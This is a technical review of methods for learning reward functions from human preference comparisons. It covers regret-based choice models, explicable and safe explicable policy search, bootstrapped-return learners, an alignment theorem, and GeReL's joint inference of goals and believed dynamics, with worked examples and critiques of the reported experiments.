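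Cho and colleagues propose labeling every clip with the policy that produced it and including that policy in the choice model. They argue that without the label, a learner may attribute a bad outcome to chance when a poor policy caused it. But the label records how the robot actually behaves, so it helps only to the extent that the person's expectations match that behavior.

### What happens with imperfect estimates

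The identity holds for exact advantages, but a real algorithm has only estimates. Knox's team studied the effect of estimation errors in small grid worlds, using choices that a program generated from the regret formula. The simulated people had correct beliefs, so the experiments test only estimation errors.

When the estimates are good, the surrogate is easier to learn from than the true reward. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent can choose the best action from the immediate reward alone, without planning and regardless of the discount factor. Across 100 grid tasks, Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, needed less experience with the estimated advantage than with the true reward. This may partly explain why the usual method works so well in practice even though partial return describes people poorly.

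The problem is that comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine a constant added to the reward at every step, which is also true for partial return. The best action should score exactly 0, but the data don't force this, so it might score 0.1 or −0.1. In a task that can end, an error of this size can matter more than the goal does. If the robot can drive in a loop that has a small positive total reward, the best policy under the learned reward is to circle forever. If every loop has a negative total, the best policy is to finish as soon as it reasonably can, even in a task where it should keep going.

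The team compared machines that trained on the estimated advantage as a reward with machines that took the action with the highest estimate. In 1,080 runs on 90 tiny grids, the two performed differently in only 75. The sign of the best loop's total, together with whether the task ought to end, predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Failures were rare on these grids but had a systematic cause. The team could not yet explain what makes the best loop's total positive or negative in a given case.

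A partial fix is to let some clips continue after the task ends, through steps in which nothing happens and the reward is 0 by definition. These steps give the learner a fixed reference point. In 30 grid tasks, they brought the best action's score closer to 0, though not all the way, and machines that treated the advantage as a reward performed poorly without them. Subtracting the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state works better, and it removed every difference between the two kinds of machine in the 90 small grids. But the team advises against it because it is correct only if people judge by regret. If they judge by partial return, the subtraction can change which policies are best.

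The paper also reinterprets how developers train chat assistants, without changing the code. A conversation has many turns, yet the usual procedure treats each reply as a complete task and ignores its effect on later turns. This would be hard to justify if the reward model contained rewards. If it contains advantages, choosing the reply with the highest score is right even in a long conversation, because the person who compared the replies has already allowed for what comes next. This is a neat explanation, but it relies on labellers to plan ahead, since a reply that causes a problem five turns later gets a low score only if somebody foresaw the problem.

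Knox's team does not recommend the mistake. They warn that the standard model often introduces an arbitrary bias towards either ending a task or avoiding its end. They think this is especially important because learning from human feedback was then the main safeguard on language models.

### Asking what people expect

A designer can also build a surrogate on purpose by changing the question people are asked. In *Explicable Policy Search*, Gong and Zhang (2022) show people two clips and ask which one is more *expected*. Their goal, unlike that of ordinary reward learning, is for a robot to do its job without surprising the people around it, since surprises reduce trust and make teamwork harder. Researchers in this area call behaviour *explicable* when it matches what an observer expects. In one of the paper's examples, a drone flies in a strong wind that the observer doesn't know about. The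 most efficient route is a smooth curve, but a zigzag stays closer to the straight line the observer expects.

The obvious way to work out what someone expects is to estimate both the dynamics they believe in and their reward function. Gong and Zhang had proposed a method for estimating them jointly two years earlier. In this paper they call that approach "possible but impractical", because the two are so hard to separate in people's feedback and there is so much to estimate. In an earlier workshop version, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, they went further and called it largely unnecessary.

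The alternative starts from the probability that the person gives to a clip. Write $p_b(s' \mid s,a)$ for the believed dynamics and $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ for the policy that the person expects. Given the first state, the clip's probability in the person's mind is the product, over its steps, of the probability of the action and the probability of what followed:

$$\prod_t \pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)\; p_b(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

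The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so each step can have its own score:

$$u(s,a,s') = \log p_b(s' \mid s,a) + \log \pi_b(a \mid s)$$

The total of $u$ over a clip has the same form as partial return, so the standard algorithm can learn $u$ from comparisons. The only change is that the person is asked which clip is more expected. Suppose the person expects the robot to take the road nine times in ten, and thinks that an attempt to cross the bridge succeeds seven times in ten. If each route takes a single step, the road clip has a probability of 0.9 and a clip of a safe crossing has a probability of $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$. The logistic formula then gives a probability of $0.9/(0.9+0.07)$, or about 0.93, that the person will call the road clip more expected.

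This surrogate contains the person's beliefs about the world directly. It contains their goals and their planning indirectly, through the policy they expect. But a high score doesn't mean that something is good. A person who thought that most crossings failed would find a clip of the robot falling into the river more expected than a clip of it reaching the far bank. A machine that maximised $u$ alone would be aiming at predictability, so Gong and Zhang keep a task reward $r$ that a designer has written, and look for the policy that maximises

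$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{robot's paths} \,\|\, \text{expected paths})$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The number $\lambda$ is the *reconciliation weight*, which sets how much task reward the robot will give up in order to meet expectations. Writing out the divergence brings in the logarithms of $p_b$ and $\pi_b$, which add up to $u$, and the logarithms of the true dynamics and the robot's own policy. On average, these last two become entropies, which measure unpredictability. The objective is then

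$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big( r + \lambda\,(u + H_{\text{dynamics}} + H_{\text{policy}}) \big)\Big]$$

This version is approximate because it applies the discount factor to terms that had none. The policy entropy also appears in other methods, where it encourages exploration. The entropy of the dynamics is unusual because it rewards the robot for going where outcomes are uncertain. Gong and Zhang reason that the robot's choices matter less in such places, so its path is more likely to match the expected one even if its policy does not.

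### Pits, ice, sand and sleet

The first tests used simulated people in four navigation tasks. The robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a pit. In two tasks, the simulated person wrongly believed that the robot was likely to fall in whenever it came near the pit. In the other two, the person thought the robot would slip on an icy road and cope well with a sandy one. The robot actually handled ice well, but sand easily trapped it in one task and only slowed it in the other.

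Gong and Zhang compared their method with three others. One used only the task reward, one used only the surrogate reward, and one learned a policy from each and multiplied the two policies. The table shows the average task return over 100 attempts.

| Task | Combined objective | Task reward only | Surrogate only | Multiplied policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pit | 95.5 | 97.5 | 74.5 | 93.9 |
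| Second pit | 94.1 | 95.7 | 23.3 | 95.6 |
| Ice, or sand that traps the robot | 96.8 | 94.5 | −50.8 | −178.8 |
| Ice, or sand that slows it | 92.4 | 93.3 | 26.5 | 90.1 |

With the combined objective, the robot detoured around the pits, which neither the task reward nor the person's expectation alone would have produced. When the sand was a trap, it took the ice, against the person's expectation. When the sand was only slow, it took the sand as expected and accepted a slightly lower return. The surrogate did badly by itself. Gong and Zhang say this is because it is hard to work out which steps deserve credit when rewards come late, and their pictures of the learned function do show a lot of uncertainty. But where the sand is a trap, the person also expects the robot to take the sand, which is the wrong choice.

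They also report that their method had the best explicability score in every task. The definition doesn't allow scores above zero, but the published scores for their method are between 92 and 95. These figures would make sense if each were the task return plus the explicability score. Subtracting the return leaves scores between −0.2 and −2.1 for the combined objective and between −2.5 and −4.9 for the task reward alone. If that reading is right, the claim holds at least against the task reward alone, which is the most important comparison.

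How sensibly the robot overrules the person depends on $\lambda$, the weight on the person's expectations, which the researchers tuned by hand for each task to values between 2.0 and 2.8. Larger values brought the robot's path closer to the one the person expected. A large enough value would presumably make the robot follow the person onto the sand and stay there. The simulated people had the same reward as the robot and differed only in their beliefs about the dynamics, so these tasks don't test the claim that one function can hold disagreements about both reward and dynamics.

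In a driving study with real people, a simulated car follows another on a highway in sleet, and the car in front suddenly slows down. Braking works poorly on the slippery road, so changing lanes is the better response. Of 14 participants who passed an attention check, 12 expected the brakes to work well. The researchers see this as availability bias, which means judging by the examples that come to mind most easily. For most drivers, those are ordinary dry days. The participants' comparisons trained the surrogate, and their ratings of how much speed, distance and lane-keeping matter supplied the task reward.

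Eleven other people then rated the three resulting drivers from 1 to 10, knowing that the road was slippery.

| Trained on | Behaviour | Average rating | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Brakes, then changes lane | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| Surrogate only | Brakes and stays in lane, getting dangerously close | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Task reward only | Changes lane at once | 5.0 | 11.9 |

An overall test found a significant difference among the three drivers (p = 0.037), but it doesn't show which pairs differ, and it treats the 33 ratings as independent although each person gave three. The raters probably shared the false belief about braking, since they liked the driver that braked into danger slightly better than the one with the highest return. Their approval therefore shows that the combined driver matched their expectations. The evidence that it was also reasonably safe is its return, which was only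 a little below the best.

### Is the surrogate "necessary and sufficient"?

Gong and Zhang say that $u$ encodes the "necessary and sufficient" information about the person's beliefs and expected policy. Sufficiency holds for their own objective, because the divergence contains the believed dynamics and the expected policy only as the sum of their logarithms. A learner that has this sum can match the person's expectations without knowing anything else about the person.

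They also claim in a proposition that $u$ is unique. The proof allows for a constant on every step, then removes it by considering clips of different lengths. But comparisons usually use clips of equal length, where the constant cancels, just as it does when a learner mistakes advantage for reward. The constant can again determine whether the robot finishes its task or lingers. Comparing clips of different lengths would identify the constant only if people judged them as the formula requires. Each further step multiplies a clip's probability by a number no greater than one, so a person would have to find almost any short clip more expected than a long one. It seems unlikely that anyone judges clips this way.

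There is a better way to fix the constant. In any state, the probabilities of all combinations of action and next state must add up to one, so the exponentials of $u$ must do so as well. This property has a further use. Adding up the exponentials over the next states alone gives

$$\sum_{s'} e^{u(s,a,s')} = \pi_b(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p_b(s' \mid s,a) = \pi_b(a \mid s)$$

The result is the expected policy, and dividing the surrogate by it gives the believed dynamics. In the river example, the exact surrogate gives 0.07 for a safe crossing and 0.03 for a crossing that ends in the water. These add up to 0.10, the chance that the robot takes the bridge, and $0.07/0.10$ gives the person's 70% confidence in a safe crossing. An exact surrogate would therefore preserve the person's beliefs about the world, and anyone could recover them from it.

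The surrogate that Gong and Zhang actually train can't separate how often the person expects the robot on the bridge from how far they trust it to get across. Its network receives the state and the action but not the next state, so it has one number for the bridge where the exact version has two. If the bridge is sound, every clip shows a safe crossing and that number settles near $\log 0.07$. The same value would result whether the person expects the robot on the bridge 10% of the time and trusts it to get across 70% of the time, or expects it there 7% of the time and trusts it completely. Gong and Zhang also limit the network's output to a fixed range and normalise it, which makes training easier but means that the exponentials of the outputs are no longer probabilities.

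Rescaling the surrogate creates a second problem. Where the person's beliefs about the dynamics are correct, the average of $\log p_b$ exactly cancels the entropy of the dynamics, so the robot gains nothing by seeking out uncertainty. After rescaling, the two no longer cancel, and the robot may have a reason to seek or avoid unpredictable places that has nothing to do with the person or the task.

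Even someone who recovered both the believed dynamics and the expected policy could not work out the reward behind them. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the problem for a noisy version of optimal behaviour that gives every action some probability. For any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy, so the reward has as many free numbers as there are states. Kim and colleagues find the same freedom in language models that reason step by step. All the rewards that make a given policy optimal differ by potential shaping, where the potential is an arbitrary function of the text so far.

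In the river example, knowing that the person gives a crossing a 70% chance makes fear a good explanation for the detour they expect, but it doesn't rule out that they also dislike robots on the bridge. This ambiguity would be harmless if the world worked as the person believes, because shaping would then leave the best policy unchanged. But the shaping here uses the average next state under the believed dynamics, so it no longer cancels under the true dynamics. Two rewards that explain the person's expectations equally well can therefore have different best policies. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can fix the reward up to a constant, but a single surrogate from a single task provides neither kind of evidence.

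### Putting limits on expectations

A robot that tries to meet false expectations can do harm, as the braking car shows. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) points out that a person's mental model may call for plans that a robot cannot carry out or lacks the resources for, and concludes that the model can guide the robot's planning but should not dictate it. In *Explicable Policy Search*, the only protection against such harm is the weight $\lambda$. This protection is weak because, in a weighted sum, enough predictability can always offset a dangerous act.

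*Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) replaces the weight with limits. The robot maximises the total of $u$, subject to a minimum task return and a maximum for each kind of safety cost. A designer may find it easier to set a minimum level of performance than to decide how many points of reward a unit of divergence is worth. The method also drops both entropies, so the robot aims for the most expected path it can safely take instead of trying to reproduce the whole spread of behaviour that the person expects.

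In one simulated test, a robot had to reach a goal past hazardous areas and some boxes. The imagined user did not know about the hazards but thought the boxes were fragile. A robot with only the task reward pushed a box aside. Robots that followed the user's expectations, with or without the task reward, avoided the boxes but drove through the hazards. The robot with limits avoided both. In another test, a real robot arm had to pass a cup to someone at a table. The person expected to get the cup close at hand, but a plastic bottle, standing in for a glass, was in the way. An arm that only met the expectation knocked the bottle over. With limits, the arm nudged the bottle aside and then put the cup where the person wanted it.

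These are demonstrations of an optimisation method, and they did not measure anyone's beliefs. The researchers assumed that they already had the surrogate, and the simulated results are averages of three runs. The safety comparison was also one-sided, because the other robots' objectives in the hazard task did not include the hazards. The limits hold only on average. Suppose a designer at the river requires an average return of 3, where the road earns 2 and the bridge 4. The most expected policy within that limit takes the road half the time and the bridge the other half, which meets the requirement but would confuse an observer. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can still break a stricter rule on a particular trip, and that the limits may be impossible to satisfy together.

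The greater difficulty is that someone has to know where the user's expectations are dangerously wrong. In the hazard task, the cost function already marked the areas that the user had failed to notice. A designer also supplies the task reward, and Gong and Zhang would keep it even if they could estimate the user's own reward perfectly, because the user may misunderstand the task. This is defensible for a car or a robot arm with a well-understood job, but it helps much less when people turned to preference comparisons because nobody could write the goal down.

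## Can goals and beliefs be learned as separate quantities?

A robot that follows people's expectations still needs somebody to supply a task reward. When nobody can write one, the learner has to infer the goal from the person's choices and separate it from their mistakes. Some researchers have tried learning the reward together with the person's estimate of what each situation is worth, without explaining where that estimate comes from. Others have tried reconstructing the dynamics the person believes in. This reveals more about the person, but the learner has to estimate much more and needs a model of how the person plans.

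### A value function beside the reward

Marklund and Van Roy take the less ambitious approach. They score a clip by its bootstrapped return,

$$f_{\text{boot}}(c) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

where $V(s_T)$ is the reward that the person expects after the clip's last state. The score goes into the usual logistic formula. A value function normally follows from the reward and the dynamics, but here $V$ is free to take any values, including badly mistaken ones. The learner adjusts $r$ and $V$ together until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It then discards $V$, and the robot plans with $r$ and the true dynamics.

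The person who thinks the bridge is slippery expects 2 points from the rest of the crossing and 3 from the rest of the road, and turning either way loses 1 point. The one-step clips therefore score 1 for the bridge and 2 for the road, and the person picks the bridge 27% of the time. A dislike of robots on bridges could produce the same 27%, because subtracting a point from the reward for turning onto the bridge changes the clip's score as much as subtracting a point from the bridge's value.

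Longer clips can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose both clips continue until the customer has the parcel, and the person expects the same future after either one. The values of those expected futures cancel, which leaves 4 points for the bridge and 2 for the road. Someone who only feared an accident sees that none happened and picks the bridge 88% of the time, while someone who dislikes robots on bridges still takes points off the bridge clip.

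This works only if people judge a finished crossing by how it went. A person who scores decisions by cumulative advantage would still penalize the robot for turning onto a dangerous bridge, and would pick the bridge only 27% of the time even after watching the robot arrive safely. The tunnel experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues was too small to show which way of judging is more common.

### The Alignment Theorem

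The case for the model rests on a theorem about two kinds of preference. Training a robot requires knowing which *lotteries* the person prefers, where a lottery is a probability distribution over endless futures. The notation $\ell \succeq \ell'$ means that the person likes lottery $\ell$ at least as much as $\ell'$. Nobody can watch an endless future, so the data consist of preferences between clips, written $c \succeq_\partial c'$. Marklund and Van Roy connect the two kinds of preference with two axioms.

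The first axiom is that a reward function can represent the person's goals. For some $r$,

$$\ell \succeq \ell' \iff \lim_{\gamma \uparrow 1} \left[ v_\gamma(\ell) - v_\gamma(\ell') \right] \ge 0$$

where $v_\gamma$ is the expected total of $r$ with discount factor $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the distant future counts almost fully, so the person prefers the lottery with the higher average reward per step. If the averages are equal, they prefer the one that collects more along the way.

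The second axiom is that people rank clips by the futures they imagine following them. The person has one policy $\pi$ and one set of dynamics $P$ in mind, such that

$$c \succeq_\partial c' \iff \mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot \mid c) \succeq \mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot \mid c')$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot \mid c)$ is the lottery that starts with the clip and continues as the person imagines. The person can be wrong about both $\pi$ and $P$. The only restriction is that, in the imagined world, the long-run share of time spent in each state must not depend on the starting state. This excludes someone who thinks a single mistake could lose the robot for good. The restriction would be reasonable for a delivery service in which a replacement robot sets out the next morning.

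By the theorem, some pair $(r, V)$ reproduces all the person's preferences between clips through bootstrapped returns. In every such pair, $r$ correctly represents the person's preferences between lotteries, so whichever one the learner finds, its reward expresses the right goal.

To see why a pair exists, take the endless future that the person imagines after a clip. Its total reward may be infinite, so subtract the average reward per step, $\bar r$, from every step. The remaining total is finite, and it splits where the clip ends:

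$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ r(s_t,a_t) - \bar r \right] + \tilde V(s_T)$$

The last term is the surplus over the average that the person expects from then on. This is a bootstrapped return. The person's beliefs affect only $\tilde V$ and the constant $\bar r$, which is the same in every state because of the restriction on imagined worlds. Subtracting a constant from every step doesn't affect comparisons between endless futures, since all of them are equally long.

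The second part requires that no other kind of reward fits the same preferences. When clips end in the same state, the value of that state cancels, so the person ranks them by the rewards inside them. Suppose two reward functions both fit, and each is rescaled so that the worst step is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. If they disagree about some other step, one might put it at 0.7 and the other at 0.5. They would then give opposite rankings of a long clip that repeats this step and a long clip in which 60% of the steps are the best kind and 40% the worst, so they cannot both match the person. The rewards must therefore agree everywhere, apart from scale and a constant.

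In ordinary utility theory, gambles reveal how strongly people prefer one thing to another. Here, long clips reveal this by mixing good and bad steps over time. They also settle the earlier question of whether a win of 11 makes up for a loss of 10, because even a person who never makes an error prefers a clip containing one of each to a clip of two safe steps.

The proof's weakness is that it needs preferences over every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including impossible ones, such as a robot turning onto the bridge a hundred times in a row without ever being on it. In practice, clips come from a robot or a simulator, so they only show sequences that can happen. Whether those are enough depends on the task.

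### One goal, two sets of beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on a five-by-five grid. Two simulated people both want a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, so that corner is worth 1 and every other square 0. Both expect the robot to get closer to the goal on 90% of its steps and stay put on the rest. One knows that the walls are solid. The other thinks the robot can leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, so this person values all the corners highly because the goal seems a step or two away from them.

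Each person compared random three-step clips by bootstrapped return, with logistic errors. The learner had to estimate a reward and a value for each square, fifty numbers in all. To make the problem harder, the researchers left out comparisons between clips that ended in the same square. The learner recovered the same reward from both people. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the root-mean-square error to 0.1, on a scale from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest.

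That is a lot of comparisons for 25 squares, considering that Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700. A neural network might need fewer, because it can apply what it learns about one state to similar ones, whereas a table learns each square separately. Using so many clips also makes it harder to assume, as the model does, that beliefs stay fixed. Anyone who watched them all would see the robot bump into walls thousands of times without reappearing on the other side, and would presumably stop believing that it could. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who are unsure about the dynamics and learn from the clips.

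Multiplying the person's values by 2, 4 or 8 made learning much slower. This is probably because, when values are much larger than rewards, the choice depends almost entirely on the last square and so reveals little about the rewards inside the clip. Comparing only clips that end in the same square removed the last square's influence and sped up learning, most of all when the values were large. A designer who can produce such pairs should use them whatever the person believes.

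### Which learner works with which chooser?

Designers don't know for certain how people choose, so Marklund and Van Roy also asked what happens when the learner assumes the wrong score. In the table, "yes" means that unlimited data of the right kind lead to a reward that matches the person's goals. For people who choose by cumulative advantage, the analysis assumes that the learner knows the true dynamics.

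| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return can handle people who choose by partial return because the learner can set $V$ to zero everywhere. Strictly, such people break the second axiom, since anyone who imagined a future would value some states more than others. Marklund and Van Roy fix this by adding a fictitious state in which nothing happens and that has no value. People who choose by partial return behave as if the world moved to that state when the clip ended.

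A learner that assumes preferences reflect cumulative advantage can make serious mistakes with the same people. Suppose a machine gets a reward slightly below zero for staying in a good state, zero for moving to a bad state, and −1 for every step in the bad state. Someone who compares one-step clips by partial return prefers the move because its immediate reward is higher. The learner infers that moving is the best action, and the machine leaves the good state.

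When people choose by cumulative advantage and have correct beliefs, all three learners succeed, because advantage used as a reward is the true reward plus potential shaping. With false beliefs, all three fail. The learner that assumes bootstrapped return can fit the choices perfectly by treating advantage as the reward and setting $V$ to zero, so the failure can't be detected from the quality of the fit. For example, if the person wrongly thinks that a robot can leave the left side of a grid and come back on the right, next to some treasure, the robot will learn to push against the left wall. Separating $V$ from $r$ therefore corrects for false beliefs when people judge by bootstrapped return, but not when they judge by cumulative advantage.

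The bottom row shows what the standard method learns from people who look ahead. No reward summed over the clip can reproduce their choices, so the result depends on which pairs the designer shows. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state the person values at 1, while another gives 0.5 and leads to a state valued at −1. The scores are 1 and −0.5, so the person picks the first about 82% of the time. If such pairs are common enough, the standard learner assigns the first action the higher reward, even if the person's values are accurate.

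Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that if every comparison is between single transitions from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together, the standard learner's reward for each state equals the person's value for it, apart from a constant. Mistaking value for reward is worse than mistaking advantage for reward. Advantage includes the *change* in value, so the robot is rewarded once for reaching a promising position, whereas using value as the reward gives it more reward for every step it stays there.

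Their example has three states, which one can picture as stages of a delivery. The robot waits at a depot for 15 steps on average, spends one step at the customer's door, where it loses 1 point, earns 20 points for handing over the parcel, and returns to the depot. An average round takes 17 steps and earns 19 points, or 1.1 per step. With these numbers, standing at the door is worth about 16.8 points more than waiting at the depot. If the learner treats that value as a reward, standing at the door forever earns 16.8 per step, while making deliveries earns only 2.1. The robot therefore stays at the door, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

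Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing between reward and value leads to this outcome if the prize is large enough and the wait long enough. With an average wait of 30 steps, it would happen if the learner gave the door a reward of 1 instead of −1. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is an error of about 0.1 in one state, similar to the typical error in the grid experiment after 15,000 comparisons. Tasks are vulnerable when the robot can seldom return to high-reward states but can easily stay in promising ones. In such tasks, approximately separating goals from beliefs may not be enough.

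### When comparisons cannot separate them

Suppose that both clips in every pair begin in the same state, and every action has one certain result. Choose any potential $\Phi$, and change the reward and the value function together:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s), \qquad V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. Over a whole clip, the potentials in the middle cancel, and the change to $V$ removes the last one. The new score therefore differs from the old one only by the potential of the first state:

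$$f'_{\text{boot}}(c) = f_{\text{boot}}(c) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Both clips have the same $\Phi(s_0)$, so it drops out of the comparison. Every choice probability stays the same, so more data cannot separate goals from beliefs. In particular, setting $\Phi$ equal to $V$ makes the value function zero and moves all of the person's expectations into the reward.

The altered reward is sometimes harmless. In the river example, it is the same reward a learner would infer from someone who expects bad steering, and the robot still takes the bridge. This requires that the data again show the crossing and that the learner know nothing follows delivery. If the learner can assign different values to different final states, the potentials no longer cancel at the end of the task, and the best policy can change.

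Several features of a task can remove the ambiguity. When clips start in different states, the starting potentials do not cancel. Random transitions also help, because if the same action in the same state can lead to different states, both outcomes have the same reward in the model, and any preference between the two one-step clips must come from $V$. In the grid experiment, clips started all over the grid and rewards depended only on the square, which helps explain why the learner succeeded without any shared final squares.

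Comparing two answers to one prompt has none of these advantages. Both answers start from the same text, and adding a given word to a text always produces the same result. If each answer is a complete clip, the learner can infer only the sum of its reward and the value of the finished text, and can divide that sum in any way. Training on the reward alone could then discard part of what the judge wanted. Different answers also end in different texts, so a designer can't make the values cancel by matching final states.

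A developer can set the value of a finished answer to zero, but this turns bootstrapped return back into partial return. The reward then includes whatever the judge expects to happen next, such as whether a program will run or whether following the advice will harm someone. To separate the reward from these expectations, the developer would have to show the judge those consequences and define the state so that different answers can share it, for example by the result of running the program.

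The same conditions appear in methods that skip the reward model. According to *SP3O*, direct preference optimisation and similar algorithms extend only to deterministic transitions and need full trajectories with a shared starting state. *SP3O* works without these restrictions. Its score, which is close to bootstrapped return, is the reward in the clip plus the value of the last state and action under the policy that produced the clip. But it treats the person's misjudgment of that value as an error of limited size, which it does not estimate.

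Making the choice model more realistic can bring the ambiguity back. In the delivery game, people gave some weight to the value of the starting state, which bootstrapped return ignores. Marklund and Van Roy mention that a term for the starting state would be easy to add. This term could help the model fit people's choices better, but it could also absorb $\Phi(s_0)$. Reward and value would then be impossible to separate when each action has only one possible result, even in clips with different starting states.

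The theorem also requires the reward to depend on states that the person can see, and it assumes unlimited data. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines the second assumption. A learned reward can contain no more information about the true reward than the data do, so a thousand answers to questions fixed in advance provide at most a thousand bits. The paper argues that a highly capable agent pursuing outcomes in a complex world would need an impractically large number of bits to be safe. This applies however well the learner separates goals from beliefs.

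### Inferring the believed dynamics

A value function shows how much a person values being on the bridge, but not why. The person may think the surface is slippery or expect bad steering. Recovering the dynamics the person believes in would help distinguish these reasons. It could also help with people who judge decisions using false beliefs, for whom every learner in the table fails.

Early work used *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the learner infers a reward from demonstrations. The demonstrated behaviour depends on the dynamics as well as the reward. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, estimated both at once by following the gradient of a combined objective, mainly because a learner may have too few observations to work out the dynamics first. On an artificial decision problem and a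 task that transferred knowledge to a new setting, the combined method needed less data and estimated both quantities more accurately.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) concentrated on mistaken beliefs. They took the person's reward as known, inferred the person's beliefs about the dynamics from their actions, and used the result to assist them. Knowing the reward makes the problem much easier. If someone trying to land a craft keeps steering the wrong way, the learner can rule out a wish to crash and look for a belief about the controls that explains the steering.

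Marklund and Van Roy suggest that learning from clip comparisons may require weaker assumptions than learning from demonstrations. A demonstrator's actions do not necessarily show whether they got what they wanted, but a judge sees the outcomes and can say whether they are good.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, tried to infer the reward and the believed dynamics together from people's judgments of a robot. Their method, GeReL, uses numerical ratings of single clips instead of choices between pairs. It assumes that a person imagines how the robot ought to behave, given their goals and beliefs, and rates a clip by how closely the robot matches. If $\tilde\pi$ is the imagined policy, the expected rating of a clip with $n$ steps is

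$$g_{\max} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/n}$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the highest possible rating. The expression in brackets multiplies the probabilities that the person gives to the robot's actions, and taking the $n$th root stops long clips from getting low ratings merely because they are long. The actual rating varies around this number with Gaussian noise.

The imagined policy is a softmax policy, which gives better actions higher probabilities without ruling out the others. The person who thinks the bridge is slippery expects 1 point in total from the bridge and 2 from the road, so they give the bridge a probability of 0.27 and the road 0.73. They would rate a one-step clip of the robot 2.7 out of 10 if it turns onto the bridge and 7.3 if it takes the road.

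Under such a policy, the logarithm of an action's probability is its value minus a smoothed maximum of the values of all the actions. GeReL's rating is therefore closely related to cumulative advantage. It describes someone who judges decisions by their own beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct. GeReL could succeed with this person because it does not use the true dynamics to interpret their judgments.

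### How GeReL works out the two unknowns

GeReL models the reward of a state as a weighted sum of features chosen by the designer, such as whether the robot is wet. It places a Gaussian prior on the weights $w$. The believed dynamics $\Theta$ contain a set of probabilities for each state-action pair, and each set has a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over probabilities that add up to one. The robot's true dynamics are known.

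The features help separate goals from beliefs. The weight for being on a bridge is the same for every bridge, while the believed chance of slipping can differ from place to place. If a person gives low ratings on wet bridges but not on dry ones, a belief about slipping explains the ratings better than a dislike of bridges. This works only if the designer did not include a feature for wet bridges.

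Calculating the exact posterior, the updated probabilities of all possible goals and beliefs given the ratings, is too hard. GeReL instead uses *variational inference*. It chooses a simpler distribution $q(w,\Theta)$ and adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[ \log p(\text{ratings}, \text{clips}, w, \Theta) - \log q(w,\Theta) \right]$$

which brings $q$ as close as possible to the true posterior. At each round, the algorithm draws sample goals and beliefs from $q$, works out the policy that a person with each combination would expect, and predicts their ratings. It then shifts $q$ towards the samples that predicted the actual ratings well, while the priors hold it back from extreme explanations.

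The distribution $q$ treats goals and beliefs as independent to keep the calculation manageable. But after seeing low ratings for the bridge, a learner should often conclude that the person either dislikes it or thinks it is slippery. Two independent distributions cannot represent that conclusion, so GeReL may settle on one explanation and give it a higher probability than the ratings justify.

### A reversed joystick and a robot with an umbrella

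Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL with simulated people on a seven-by-seven grid. One corner had a reward of 5 and another a penalty of 5, and both affected the squares around them. The simulated person thought the up and down controls were reversed in one version, and had all four directions mixed up in the other.

The table compares GeReL with three other methods. The first is a version of Herman and colleagues' algorithm adapted to ratings. The second is GeReL with the person's beliefs fixed at the true dynamics. The third is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way of learning from demonstrations, which also assumes that the person's beliefs are correct. The numbers show how far each method's estimates were from the true reward and from the person's actual beliefs, so lower is better.

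| Method | Reward error, reversed | Belief error, reversed | Reward error, mixed up | Belief error, mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| Herman and colleagues' method, adapted | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| GeReL with beliefs fixed at the truth | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| Maximum-entropy method | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

With reversed controls, both methods that assumed correct beliefs learned roughly the opposite of the true preferences. That makes sense because a person who wants the robot to go down but rates "up" highly appears to want it at the top. GeReL recovered the beliefs almost exactly but removed only about half of the error in the reward. The conditions favoured GeReL because, apart from some randomness, the simulated people rated clips as it assumes.

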